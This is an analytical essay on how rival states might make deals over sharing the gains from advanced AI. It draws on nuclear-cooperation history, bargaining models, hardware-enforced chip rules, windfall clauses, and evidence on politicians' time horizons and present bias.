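The precedent of civilian nuclear cooperation would count against sharing AI technology if it helped states build bombs. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on such cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, argues that aid makes governments more willing to start a programme because it creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of scientific knowledge.

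Matthew Fuhrmann developed the argument in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), whose cases include American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986. The United States could stop helping Iran after the 1979 revolution, but it could not take back the training and equipment it had already supplied.

In *Correspondence* (2010), four scholars responded to the 2009 article, including Matthew Kroenig, whose own research linked the spread of weapons to a narrower category of sensitive aid, such as help with enriching uranium. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) most directly challenged the idea that civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. It found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, or to acquire them once they had tried. According to Miller's policy brief *Nuclear Energy and the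 Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, more than fifteen countries have sought the bomb since the mid-1950s, and only five of them already had energy programmes.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measure different things. A state can receive training or a research reactor without having a nuclear power programme. Some of Fuhrmann's correlation may also arise because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to sign cooperation agreements. He also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme, which suggests that aid tied to a commitment is safer than aid alone.

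Miller agrees that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks that political obstacles offset this. An energy programme is visible, so foreign intelligence agencies notice a weapons effort sooner. It also depends on imported reactors and enriched uranium, which suppliers can cut off. He thinks the threat of a cut-off helped keep Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan from building weapons.

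The suppliers' leverage came largely from goods they could stop delivering, while Stafford and Trager's argument rests on knowledge that the leader can't take back. The NPT provided for sharing both. A similar AI deal might share know-how so that the follower could resume racing, and keep supplying computing power that the leader could cut off if the follower did.

### Knowledge that the leader cannot take back

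Trager himself gives the strongest reason for caution. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), he warns that stopping states from using know-how they already have may be much harder than keeping them from getting it. He is writing about autonomous weapons, but the point applies to any AI knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

The model allows for part of this problem. The discoveries the leader shares lead towards TAI, and the deal holds only because the follower stays the same distance behind. This works if the danger is being overtaken, but less well if the danger is the follower reaching some fixed level of capability, such as being able to design a pathogen, because a follower two steps behind a fast-moving leader would soon reach that level.

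The baseline game shows how this could undo a deal. Suppose each round's shared knowledge makes the forbidden programme more tempting, so that the follower's cost of holding back rises by 1 a round from 20. After 30 rounds, it equals the 50 that restraint is worth to the leader, and no payment can suit both. If both sides foresee this, the deal unravels from the start. If the cost levels off at 30 instead, payments from 33.3 to 45 hold at a discount factor of 0.9. Cash causes a different problem, because it makes the follower's restraint less valuable to the leader.

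A leader might also refuse to share technology for military reasons. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) finds that this can happen with a general-purpose technology in a model where two countries divide their resources between production and arms. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, while a capable and highly hostile one may cut corners. Sharing that narrows the gap with a hostile rival could therefore cause the accidents it was meant to prevent.

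Safety knowledge may be the easiest technology to share first. The United States developed locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation and, as Trager notes, shared the technology with the Soviet Union. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research. In its model, the leader's know-how can also spread to the follower without any agreement. This would weaken Stafford and Trager's bargain, because the follower has less reason to give something up for knowledge it will soon gain anyway.

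The ways of sharing AI gains therefore affect the follower's threat quite differently.

| What the leader shares | What happens to the gap during the deal | What the follower keeps if sharing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It widens | The money already paid |
| Access through an interface | It widens | Almost nothing |
| A copy of a finished model | It widens between copies | A model that slowly becomes outdated |
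| Knowledge of how to build models | It can stay constant | The ability to resume racing |

Sharing money or access leaves the follower weaker each year, although having a copy of the model slows the decline. Sharing resources is the only one of the three methods that can preserve the follower's threat, and only if the resources include the knowledge needed to build new models. Rented computing time helps to the extent that the follower's engineers learn from using it, but the leader can switch it off.

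Knowledge alone may not be enough for a follower to carry out its threat to resume research. In Stafford and Trager's model, any state can resume research by paying the cost, but a real follower would also need advanced chips, and the leader may control who can buy them. The deal would therefore suit states such as the Netherlands or Taiwan, which already have strong positions in the chip supply chain, better than a state that would need the leader's permission to buy chips.

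## The view that deals must bind before anyone has won

A state that might still win the race for advanced AI can trade on its chance of winning. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this trade to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Likewise, the United States and China could both gain by agreeing how to divide future resources while neither knows who will dominate. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a risk to insure against, so it has no reason to sign.

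### A sure fifth or a one-in-five chance

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of ending up with all future resources and the follower has a 20% chance. As in the earlier example of a lead that changes hands, each state's benefit is the square root of its share, so having everything is worth 1. The follower's gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.447. The leader also does better with a guaranteed 80%, which is worth √0.8 ≈ 0.894, than with its gamble, which is worth 0.8.

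Other divisions would work too. A state whose chance of winning is p will accept any guaranteed share above p², because the square root of p² is p. The follower would settle for as little as 4% and the leader for 64%, which leaves 32% of all future resources to bargain over. In general, the amount left over is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², or 2p(1 − p), which is largest when the odds are even.

States are more cautious in Forethought's example. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources, the loser keeps 1, and each state's benefit is the logarithm of what it holds. With even odds of winning, either state would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of gambling.

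| Leader's chance of winning | Left to bargain over, square-root benefit | Left to bargain over, logarithmic benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% |

Forethought also proves that the two states should expect this surplus to shrink if they wait. If either state expected the odds to move in a particular direction, it would already have adjusted its estimate. Suppose the leader's chance is 80% today and will be either 70% or 90% next year, with equal probability. With square-root benefits, the surplus will then be either 42% or 18%, an average of 30%, compared with 32% today.

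The leading state may still want to hold out, since what it would get without a deal tends to improve with time. Forethought replies that the other state can offer it a larger share for signing now and still gain from the deal. This assumes that the two states bargain efficiently, and Fearon's war of attrition is a model of how they might not.

The two states must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56% of the gains under square-root benefits, and no division can satisfy both. With logarithmic benefits, they could agree to split the gains equally even if each thought its own chance was as high as 92%. So how overconfident the states can be and still reach a deal depends heavily on how much governments fear ending up with nothing.

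### Why the winner would want to back out

If the leader wins, keeping its promise is worth 0.894 and breaking it is worth 1. Its preferences haven't changed since it signed, but it signed because it might lose, and that risk is gone. If the follower wins, it would gain about five times as much by breaking its promise, because it promised to hand over 80%. Kydland and Prescott saw the same problem in patents.

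A penalty could make the winner keep the deal. In the example, a leader certain of being punished would keep it if the penalty took away at least the 20% the leader had promised. A penalty that might fail has to be larger. A threat to destroy half of everything the leader had won would work if the leader thought it at least 36% likely to succeed.

The baseline game shows what patience does here. Once the leader no longer needs the follower's cooperation, each payment of 30 is a pure cost. Suppose the leader would lose a deposit of f, once, if it stopped paying. It keeps paying only if

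f ≥ 30 / (1 − δ_L),

which is 60 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 300 at 0.9. While the leader still needs the follower, patience helps sustain the payments, but after a permanent win it makes them harder to sustain, because a patient winner cares about all the payments it would save. A penalty that recurs every round avoids this problem. A loss of 30 a round is enough whatever the discount factor.

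### Promising restraint in advance

A leader might try to reassure the follower simply by showing good intentions early. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether that could work for a more modest promise than sharing income. In their scenario, the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it get its way indefinitely. It wants its rivals to believe it won't threaten their survival, so that they don't start a preventive war.

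In the model, the government is either restrained or aggressive, and only the government knows which. It sends a signal that costs m. The rival then decides whether to start a war that costs each side c. If there is no war, the government gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival V_B, which is more than c.

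The result depends on when the government pays m. If it pays only when it breaks its promise, both types will make the promise and keep it, as long as m ≥ V_D. The rival never learns which type it faces, but doesn't need to, because the penalty makes both types behave alike. A deposit that the government gets back if it keeps its promise works the same way.

Patell and Guest prove that a restrained government cannot distinguish itself from an aggressive one by spending money regardless of what happens later. An aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a war, so it will match whatever a restrained one is willing to spend. Penalties for breaking a promise can distinguish the two, but only when an aggressive government would rather fight now than gain the advantage and leave it unused.

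Governments also change. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained government turns aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage, and find that the rival attacks if p is greater than c/V_B, its loss from war divided by its loss from being overrun. If the rival would lose 30 from war and 100 from being overrun, it tolerates a chance of up to 30%. A penalty greater than V_D, the value of domination, would restrain even an aggressive government, so this risk matters only if the penalty is too small. But a later government may value domination more than anyone expected when the penalty was set.

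Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could be a large enough penalty, because a dominant state may not care what others think of it and voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. They are more optimistic when the rival is unsure that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would abuse it. If the rival gives each a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the combined chance is about 22%, below the 30% limit. Modest assurances might then be enough to prevent a war, but they would not make a winner hand over a fifth of its income.

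### Growing in step

One way to sustain a deal is to prevent either state from winning outright. Under Forethought's "iterated growth", the two states expand in proportion, roughly keeping the balance they agreed on, and if one grows too fast, the other retaliates. This makes the deal a repeated game again, so patient states can sustain it. Each state's remaining strength stops the other from taking everything.

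That protection fails if a single grab can be decisive, so the states might have to stay vulnerable on purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, which kept both superpowers exposed to retaliation. Each party to an AI deal could similarly keep a way to disable the other's capabilities. This arrangement is weakest against technology that a state can build in secret, because the other state might notice too late to respond.

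A deal could also cover only a limited period, for example by dividing the resources that will be useful within the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible.

But a fixed term gives up much of the insurance. Two states with even odds today might agree on equal shares for 20 years. If one has a 90% chance of winning when the term ends, it will accept no less than 81% of the gains in a new deal, assuming benefits grow with the square root of a state's share. Both states can foresee this, so they have reason to race for a strong position before the deal expires, and the race could end the deal early.

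### Machines that carry out the threat

Forethought suggests that a state could make its threats credible by leaving retaliation to an AI system that would carry it out even when the state no longer gained from doing so. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system had a similar purpose in nuclear war, but an AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. A state could also install a system that would damage the state's own assets if it broke the deal. This would bind the state even after its rival had become too weak to punish it.

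It then matters whether the winner can remove or bypass the system. Patell and Guest discuss a switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. The United States could get around it by training new AI systems that the switch does not control. They suggest the switch could also respond to attempts to do this, but consider the idea very speculative. The United States would also need to be sure that a rival couldn't set off the switch with forged evidence.

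The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. If any participant complained, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No government had to assemble a majority to punish Iran. But other states carried out that punishment, and they were much stronger than Iran.

A third party could hold a deposit instead. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Because the United States could still use the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely. If the deposit had to be returned at some point, the United States could wait until then and break its promise.

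Growth weakens any deposit of fixed size. If the leader's economy grows tenfold, a deposit that was worth 10% of its output is then worth only 1%. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows. A winner could also take the deposited chips back by force, though it would have to do so before the host could destroy them.

Forethought's most ambitious proposal is a military force that the United States and China would build together and put under the control of AI systems bound to enforce the deal. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI systems could, in principle, be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The force would have to stay stronger than either state as both developed better weapons, so the two would have to keep giving it their best technology.

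Merging functions would be a less drastic version. The members of the European Union gradually pooled trade policy, competition rules and, for some, their currency, partly to make war between them less likely. If the leader and the follower developed their most advanced AI in a single project, neither could easily leave and take all of it. But a leader with access to everything in the project might no longer need its partner, so each side's contribution would have to stay hard to replace.

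### Limits built into chips

Because AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, a deal might be enforced through the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor sealed into each AI chip. It could block computations that broke agreed rules, and it would accept new rules only if all the designated governments had signed them cryptographically. The rules could require a state to share its leading models, although Aarne and Petrie expect this to be hard to enforce on the chip itself.

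A winner couldn't rewrite these rules alone. It could start making chips without the processor, but replacing its existing stock would take time, and the others could respond in the meantime. Rules could also expire after, say, three months, so that chips would lock unless every government signed a renewal. This gives a weak state a veto, but it also lets any signatory demand concessions by threatening not to renew.

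In the worst case, a government finds a way around the restrictions, keeps it secret, unlocks its own chips, and then refuses to sign the update that would unlock everyone else's. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing may be more stable than one in which they enforce rules. If one state cheated on a reporting agreement, the other could drop its own restraint at once.

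They analyse this with a small model. The value of keeping the agreement is 1, and the value of winning the race is U. If someone cheats, an open race follows, which ends in catastrophe for both states with probability d. If it does not, the first state to cheat wins with probability q. The agreement holds if

U(1 − d)q < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state keeps the agreement unless it thinks cheating would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie admit that this assumption may understate the temptation to cheat.

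Under the 80–20 deal, U is 1/0.894, or 1.12, for the leader and 2.24 for the follower. With the same 10% risk of catastrophe, the leader cheats only if it is more than 99% sure of winning, while the follower cheats if its chance of winning is above 50%. Once the leader has won, however, the risk of catastrophe is gone and q is 1, so the left side of the formula is 1.12 and the leader breaks the deal. Limits on chips therefore have to prevent a state from gaining a secure victory, because they may not hold it to the deal afterwards.

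### Shares in the winner

The follower could instead own part of the companies that might win. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that corporations develop AGI under rules set by a government, with investors from many countries whose property would be at lower risk of government seizure. Both individuals and foreign governments could buy shares. A follower that held 20% of the winning company would receive its share of the profits without a treaty on transfers.

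The main protection for the follower's shares is existing property law. *open global investment comparisons and critique* reports Bostrom's view that property norms have held up well in practice, unlike newly invented institutions. A government that seized foreign shares would also alarm its own investors. But a 50% tax on the company's profits would halve the follower's income from its shares without seizing them. Shares also give their owner no means of enforcement once the host government stops caring about foreign investment.

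Cross-ownership could also fail if a chief executive whose company has developed AGI deceives the board or ignores the shareholders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, or has tested whether it can. Cross-ownership is therefore most reliable if AI makes companies very profitable but leaves courts and governments in charge.

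An older, company-level version of early sharing is the windfall clause, which commits a firm to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The Future of Humanity Institute's report on the idea proposes that firms sign a contract with a separate body that would receive and distribute the money. That body could take a firm to court, whereas one state can sue another only if the other consents.

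*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) tests the idea with an existing model of an AI race. When no firm is clearly ahead, some clause would often, in theory, lead every firm to develop AI safely and raise every firm's expected payoff. Firms rarely want to withdraw even after they learn each other's capabilities. But a firm that learns it is ahead has not yet won, and the clause would still need a court that could make the winner pay.

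Who spends the money also matters. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a windfall clause could make the race worse if the winning firm's managers choose the beneficiaries, because a chief executive may hate the thought of a rival spending trillions on causes he opposes. It suggests fixing the beneficiaries in advance. States have at least as much reason to worry about how a rival would spend the money, so a follower should prefer income it can spend as it likes to a winner's promise to benefit humanity.

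### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The strongest objection to early deals is that the ignorance that makes them possible could also make them unwise. Forethought worries that a party may later realise its reasoning was poor even given what it could have known at the time, which is different from buying insurance and turning out not to need it. A government might trade away a claim on future resources because it can't imagine what they could be used for, and a binding device would then make the mistake permanent.

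Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Poor states could make the same mistake by selling their claims on AI income to pay urgent debts.

Forethought proposes guardrails, mostly for private deals. People might have to show that they understand a deal before signing it. Courts already cancel contracts that people signed under duress or by mistake, and society could widen those grounds for deals about future resources. The parties could agree that a future AI model may cancel the deal if it finds that they badly misjudged the terms. Other rules could forbid harmful uses of the resources, such as building weapons.

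Some of these guardrails weaken the binding devices. A winner looking for an excuse to back out could use a power to cancel unwise deals, and if the winner built the AI model that judges the case, the loser would have little reason to trust the verdict. A time limit also lets the parties correct mistakes, but it leads them to race before the deal expires.

A cap on how much anyone can commit works better. Forethought's figure for individuals is 10% of their eventual claim. In the 80–20 example, the states could put only part of future resources under the deal and let the winner take the rest.

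| Resources under the deal | Follower's expected benefit | Leader's expected benefit | What the leader gains by breaking the deal if it wins | What the follower gains by breaking it if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.800 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.849 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 50% | 0.408 | 0.885 | 0.051 | 0.225 |
| All | 0.447 | 0.894 | 0.106 | 0.553 |

With a 10% cap, the follower still gets more than 40% of the improvement that a full deal would bring, and the leader about half. The temptation to break the deal falls by more than 90% for both, so a much weaker binding device might be enough. A cap works well because the first few percent matter most to a state that would otherwise have nothing. If a state's benefit rose in proportion to its resources, insurance would have no value and no deal, small or large, would help.

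Caps do not protect states outside the deal. Forethought's general case for early agreements is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. It also argues that a future with two great powers would be more diverse than one with a single ruler. But if the United States and China divided all future resources between them, they would also decide how much everyone else got. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that a deal between the great powers could be enforced, though more hopeful than not, and recommends starting with a small set of the most promising deals.

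## How far ahead policymakers look

A deal over AI income might run for thirty years, while the president who has to approve this year's payment may leave office in January. The calculations so far use one discount factor for each state, as if it were a single long-lived person. In practice, presidents, cabinets and legislators decide whether to pay, so the outcome depends on how much they care about the years in which their state would be punished for not paying. They may care less than their citizens do, because they favour the present or because they expect to have left office by then.

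### Extra weight on the present

A decision-maker with present bias multiplies every later payoff by β, a number below 1, on top of normal discounting. A gain of 1 in every round is then worth 1 for the current round plus βδ + βδ² + βδ³ and so on, and those later terms add up to βδ/(1 − δ). In the baseline game, the leader gains 50 − s in each round by keeping the deal and takes 50 once by cheating. It therefore pays only if

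(50 − s) × (1 + βδ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 50.

The second bracket equals (1 − δ + βδ)/(1 − δ). Dividing both sides by it and solving for s gives

**s ≤ b·βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)**.

Without bias, β is 1 and this limit equals the earlier cap of δ·b. With bias, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ) replaces δ as the effective discount factor. The follower will cooperate only if the payment is at least k divided by its own effective discount factor. The table shows both limits when the two states have a δ of 0.9 and the same bias.

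| β | Effective discount factor | Smallest lasting payment | Largest lasting payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 22.2 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 24.4 | 40.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.643 | 31.1 | 32.1 |

Halving the weight on the whole future lowers the cap by only about 4, because half of a very large loss still deters cheating. Less patient states start with a smaller gap between the cap and the follower's minimum. At a δ of 0.7, a β of 0.5 lowers the cap to 26.9 and raises the follower's minimum to 37.1, so no deal holds.

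A biased leader will also promise more than it will pay. Suppose its β is 0.2 and it is deciding today about payments that start next round. All the payoffs lie in the future, so β shrinks both sides of the comparison equally, and the leader thinks any payment up to 45 is worth making. When next round arrives, it will pay at most 32.1. If it signs for 40, it intends to pay but defaults when the first payment is due.

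Shorter rounds helped unbiased states, and they also help this leader a lot. With quarterly payments, its cap rises from 32.1 a year to about 44 if the bias favours only the current quarter, and to about 45 if it favours the whole coming year.

Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, went beyond constant payments and studied everything that players with a common β and δ can sustain. A biased player might be content with its move today and still want to plan a different move for tomorrow, as in one of their examples, where β is 1/3 and δ is 6/7. They prove that this conflict never limits what players can sustain. If a course of play gives nobody a reason to cheat today, the players can support it with threats that also remove any wish to plan cheating for later. Permanent breakdown is such a threat in the baseline game.

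Chade and his co-authors also show that bias does more damage than ordinary impatience. Unbiased players with a δ of 0.643 can reach every combination of average payoffs that players with a β of 0.2 and a δ of 0.9 can reach. Reducing the bias can also shrink the set of possible outcomes. A punishment of one painful round followed by normal dealing hurts a biased player most, so it becomes weaker as the bias falls. The set can't shrink this way in games like the baseline game, where a breakdown of cooperation is the worst that either side can impose. The folk theorem still holds, and in the baseline game very high patience makes up for a strong bias. At a β of 0.2 and a δ of 0.99, the cap is 47.6.

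### Leaders who may lose office

Suppose the leader's president has a δ of 0.95, cares only about rounds in office, and has a 60% chance of staying in office each round, with no return after losing it. The next round then counts for 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 of the current one, the round after that for 0.57², and so on. This is ordinary discounting with a lower factor, so the cap is 0.57 × 50 = 28.5, compared with 47.5 for a president who is sure of staying.

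Now suppose the president has a 60% chance of governing in each later round, regardless of who governed before. Every later round then counts for 0.6 of its normal discounted value, equivalent to a β of 0.6. The cap is 50 × 0.57/0.62, or about **46**. The difference is so large because the president's chance of governing ten rounds from now is 60% with independent draws and 0.6% if a defeat is final.

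Most politicians are between these extremes. The next table keeps the 60% chance of staying in office and varies the chance that a defeated president wins office back in each round.

| Chance of returning each round | Largest lasting payment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.5 |
| 5% | 37.8 |
| 10% | 40.9 |
| 20% | 43.5 |
| 60% | 46.0 |

Even a small chance of returning to office makes a big difference, which suggests that parties should be more reliable partners than individuals. In *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation*, Aguiar and Amador (2011) model parties that take turns in government. The government can default on foreign debt or seize investors' capital, and each party prefers the country to spend while that party is in office. Aguiar and Amador show that such a government behaves much like a present-biased person, and exactly like one when being in office does not make a party more likely to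 stay there. In their model, the parties are equally matched, so with two parties each one's long-run chance of governing is one half, and the cap at a δ of 0.95 is 45.2. The 60% case extends the paper's argument to a party that is stronger than its rivals.

Parties usually care somewhat about the country when in opposition. If a party values income in opposition half as much as income in office, and governs half the time, its β is 0.75 and its cap is 46.7. Aguiar and Amador also point out that the bias affects only the near future. A party is about as likely to govern in 2050 as in 2051, so it weighs those two years against each other as an ordinary citizen would.

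All these figures assume that whoever takes over keeps the deal. If the opposition would cancel it on taking office, the governing party's gains end with its first defeat, and its cap is 28.5 even if it expects to govern again. The follower faces the same 40% risk each round. With a δ of 0.95, it needs at least 20/0.57 = 35.1, which is above the cap, so no deal is possible. A deal that only one party supports can therefore fail even when both states are very patient.

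The United States joined the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran under Barack Obama and left both under Donald Trump. *Re-election and Renegotiation* discusses both agreements and models talks in which one government may lose office before they end and any early agreement becomes the starting point for later bargaining. In the model, the threat of turnover makes success more likely in some cases and ruins the talks in others. *Elections and Political Polarisation* (Spycher 2024) gives the mismatch between short election cycles and long treaty commitments as one possible reason for the limited success of climate cooperation.

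### When voters reward or punish the deal

Elections can also make politicians keep promises. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, model a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries whose politicians serve limited terms but can stand again. They show that the hope of re-election can make cooperation easier to sustain than it would be between rulers who govern forever. In an earlier version, Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, the two countries' terms are staggered, and politicians can sustain full cooperation only if they can be re-elected.

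In the baseline game, suppose that the president whose defeat would be final values holding office at H a round, apart from any AI income, and that breaking the deal cuts the chance of winning the next election from 60% to 40%. The loss of votes adds 0.95 × 0.2 × H to the cap on what the president will pay, which becomes 28.5 + 0.19H. If H is 100, the cap is 47.5, the same as for a president who never faces an election. A larger H raises the cap further.

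But voters may dislike sending money abroad. If breaking the deal raises the chance of re-election from 60% to 70%, the cap becomes 28.5 − 0.095H. When H is 100, the cap is 19, less than cooperation costs the follower.

After a missed payment, the follower could refuse to deal with the president who cheated but offer to resume with any successor. A president who cares only about rounds in office would then lose as much as if bargaining had broken down permanently, while the two countries would lose much less. Voters would also have a reason to change presidents.

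The best evidence on how elections affect American legislators comes from trade. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi 2014) examines 7,664 individual votes by members of Congress, cast in 29 roll calls on major bills to liberalise trade between 1973 and 2005. House members serve two-year terms, while senators serve six years and a third of them face election every two years. This makes it possible to compare senators voting on the same bill at different distances from an election.

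Senators were about 9 percentage points more likely than House members to support a liberalisation bill, after allowing for party, age, state and other differences. But senators in the last two years of their terms, who faced election at the same time as House members, did not differ significantly from them. Among senators alone, average support was 84% in the first two years of a term, and those in their last two years were about 8 points less likely to support liberalisation. Conconi and her colleagues describe this gap as around 10 percentage points, but that figure is the 8 points as a share of the 84% average.

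The same senator was also about 9 percentage points less likely to support a bill near an election, so personal differences between senators don't explain the pattern. Hillary Clinton, for example, voted for four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and against two in the last two years. Even senators from states where most trade-related jobs were in export industries became less supportive near elections.

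The effect disappeared among senators who were retiring and among those who had last won by more than 60 points. Both groups were small, and the second made up only about 5% of the observations, so these tests could easily miss a small effect. Still, the result for retiring senators counts against the assumption that politicians care only about their time in office. If they did, senators about to leave should care least about the long-term gains from trade, but they were no more hostile to trade than before. Pressure from voters seems to have mattered more than a short remaining term.

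Research on war points the other way. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) reports an exception to the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. Pairs of democracies in which at least one has term limits are as prone to conflict as pairs that include an autocracy. In democracies that allow two terms, conflict is also more likely in the second, when the leader can't stand again.

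The two results are consistent if voters punish leaders for wars and senators for opening markets. A yearly payment to a foreign government probably resembles trade more than war. Opponents can attack the payment because it appears in the budget, while voters can't easily see the benefits, such as a steadier supply of chips or a rival's restraint. But the evidence covers votes on new agreements rather than decisions to break old ones, and voters may be less forgiving of a government that breaks its word.

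### Groups with patient and impatient members

A cabinet can be present-biased even when none of its members is. Suppose it has two members with constant discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and decides by averaging their valuations. A payoff worth 1 now is worth (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 to the group if it is delayed by one round, a 30% discount. If it is delayed by two rounds, it is worth (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, which is only about 24% less than 0.7. The discount for each further round keeps falling towards 10%, the patient member's rate, because the impatient member gives almost no weight to distant payoffs.

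Now suppose that paying 20 in 2030 will bring benefits worth 27.5 in 2031. In 2027 the cabinet values the payment at 8.5 and the benefit at 9.9, so it approves the plan. In 2030 it values the payment at 20 and the benefit at 19.25, so it refuses to pay. Neither member has changed their mind, since the patient one supported the plan all along and the impatient one always opposed it.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that this problem is general. If the members of a group discount the future differently, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous views and isn't a dictatorship leads to inconsistent plans. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, note that even a well-meaning government will be time-inconsistent if its citizens have different discount factors.

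A group's inconsistency doesn't always make it a bad partner. In the baseline game, the patient cabinet member would pay up to 45 if deciding alone, and the other up to 25. Together they would pay up to 41.7, because the patient member has much more to lose from a breakdown and so counts for more in the average. A simple majority vote ignores how strongly members feel. If a third member has a discount factor of 0.5, the majority would pay no more than 25.

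### Democracies and autocracies

The baseline game doesn't support a simple ranking of autocrats and elected politicians by how far ahead they look, although people often say that autocrats can plan for decades while elected politicians can't see past the next vote. An autocrat with a δ of 0.95 and a 5% risk each round of losing power for good has a cap of 45.1. With the same δ, a party that alternates evenly in power with one rival has a cap of 45.2 if both parties keep the deal. The autocrat's cap falls to 38 if the risk is 20%, and the party's cap is much lower than 45 if the two parties disagree about the deal.

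Aguiar and Amador note that Asia and Latin America have changed governments about equally often, but Latin America has had far more military coups and other major breaks. In Africa, leaders have changed less often, but more than half of the changes have come through coups. A ruler who loses power in a coup usually loses it for good, so even a long-serving ruler may not care about the distant future.

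Democracies are more likely than other countries to sign environmental treaties. Harstad and Kessler think frequent changes of government help explain this, since a government that expects to lose power has more reason to bind its successor. Countries that are becoming democracies are also especially likely to join environmental organisations, perhaps because new governments want to lock in reforms. But signing a treaty is much easier than making a costly payment every year. Harstad and the economist Marco Battaglini argue that governments sometimes sign weak treaties to improve their chances at the next election.

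The evidence on war favours democracies whose leaders can seek re-election, and the evidence on trade shows elected politicians giving way to short-term pressure. Neither shows which type of government is more likely to keep paying money it has promised. In the United States and China, the two states most likely to lead in AI, each leader's circumstances may matter more than the type of government. The US constitution bars Trump from another term, though his party could hold the presidency after him. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and no rule fixes when Xi must leave or who will replace him.

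### What could lengthen the horizon

Governments that distrust their successors, or their own future selves, have a reason to bind them. Harstad and Kessler model this with environmental treaties. Each government wants later governments to cut pollution but would rather not bear the cost itself. Frequent turnover and polarised parties make this bias worse. A treaty whose obligations start next round therefore appeals to the government that signs it.

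Some present bias can increase a treaty's membership, but too much makes the treaty unenforceable. If the treaty requires members to do what is best for the whole group and governments have no present bias, at most three countries will join. With a β of 0.8, and pollution that does a tenth as much harm to each other country as at home, up to eight will. Because other members can retaliate against a violation only later, no such treaty in the model can enforce itself unless β is above 1/δ − 1, which is 0.11 when δ is 0.9 and 0.67 when δ is 0.6.

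This mechanism would probably be weaker for AI payments. A country that cuts pollution also cleans its own air, and Harstad and Kessler find that the effect is strongest when such local benefits are large. Money sent to a follower benefits the leader's citizens only through what the follower does in return. Treaties also have no enforcer of their own, as Conconi noted in an earlier working paper, although people often expect them to make domestic policies harder to reverse. The US Senate ratified the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later with six months' notice.

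Treaties have one advantage over purely domestic rules. If a government breaks its own rule, the next government can declare a fresh start without anyone outside agreeing to it. Harstad and Kessler argue that this makes domestic punishments hard to believe. With a treaty, the other country must also agree to forgive, and it may demand something in return, as in the round of penance that restarts the baseline game.

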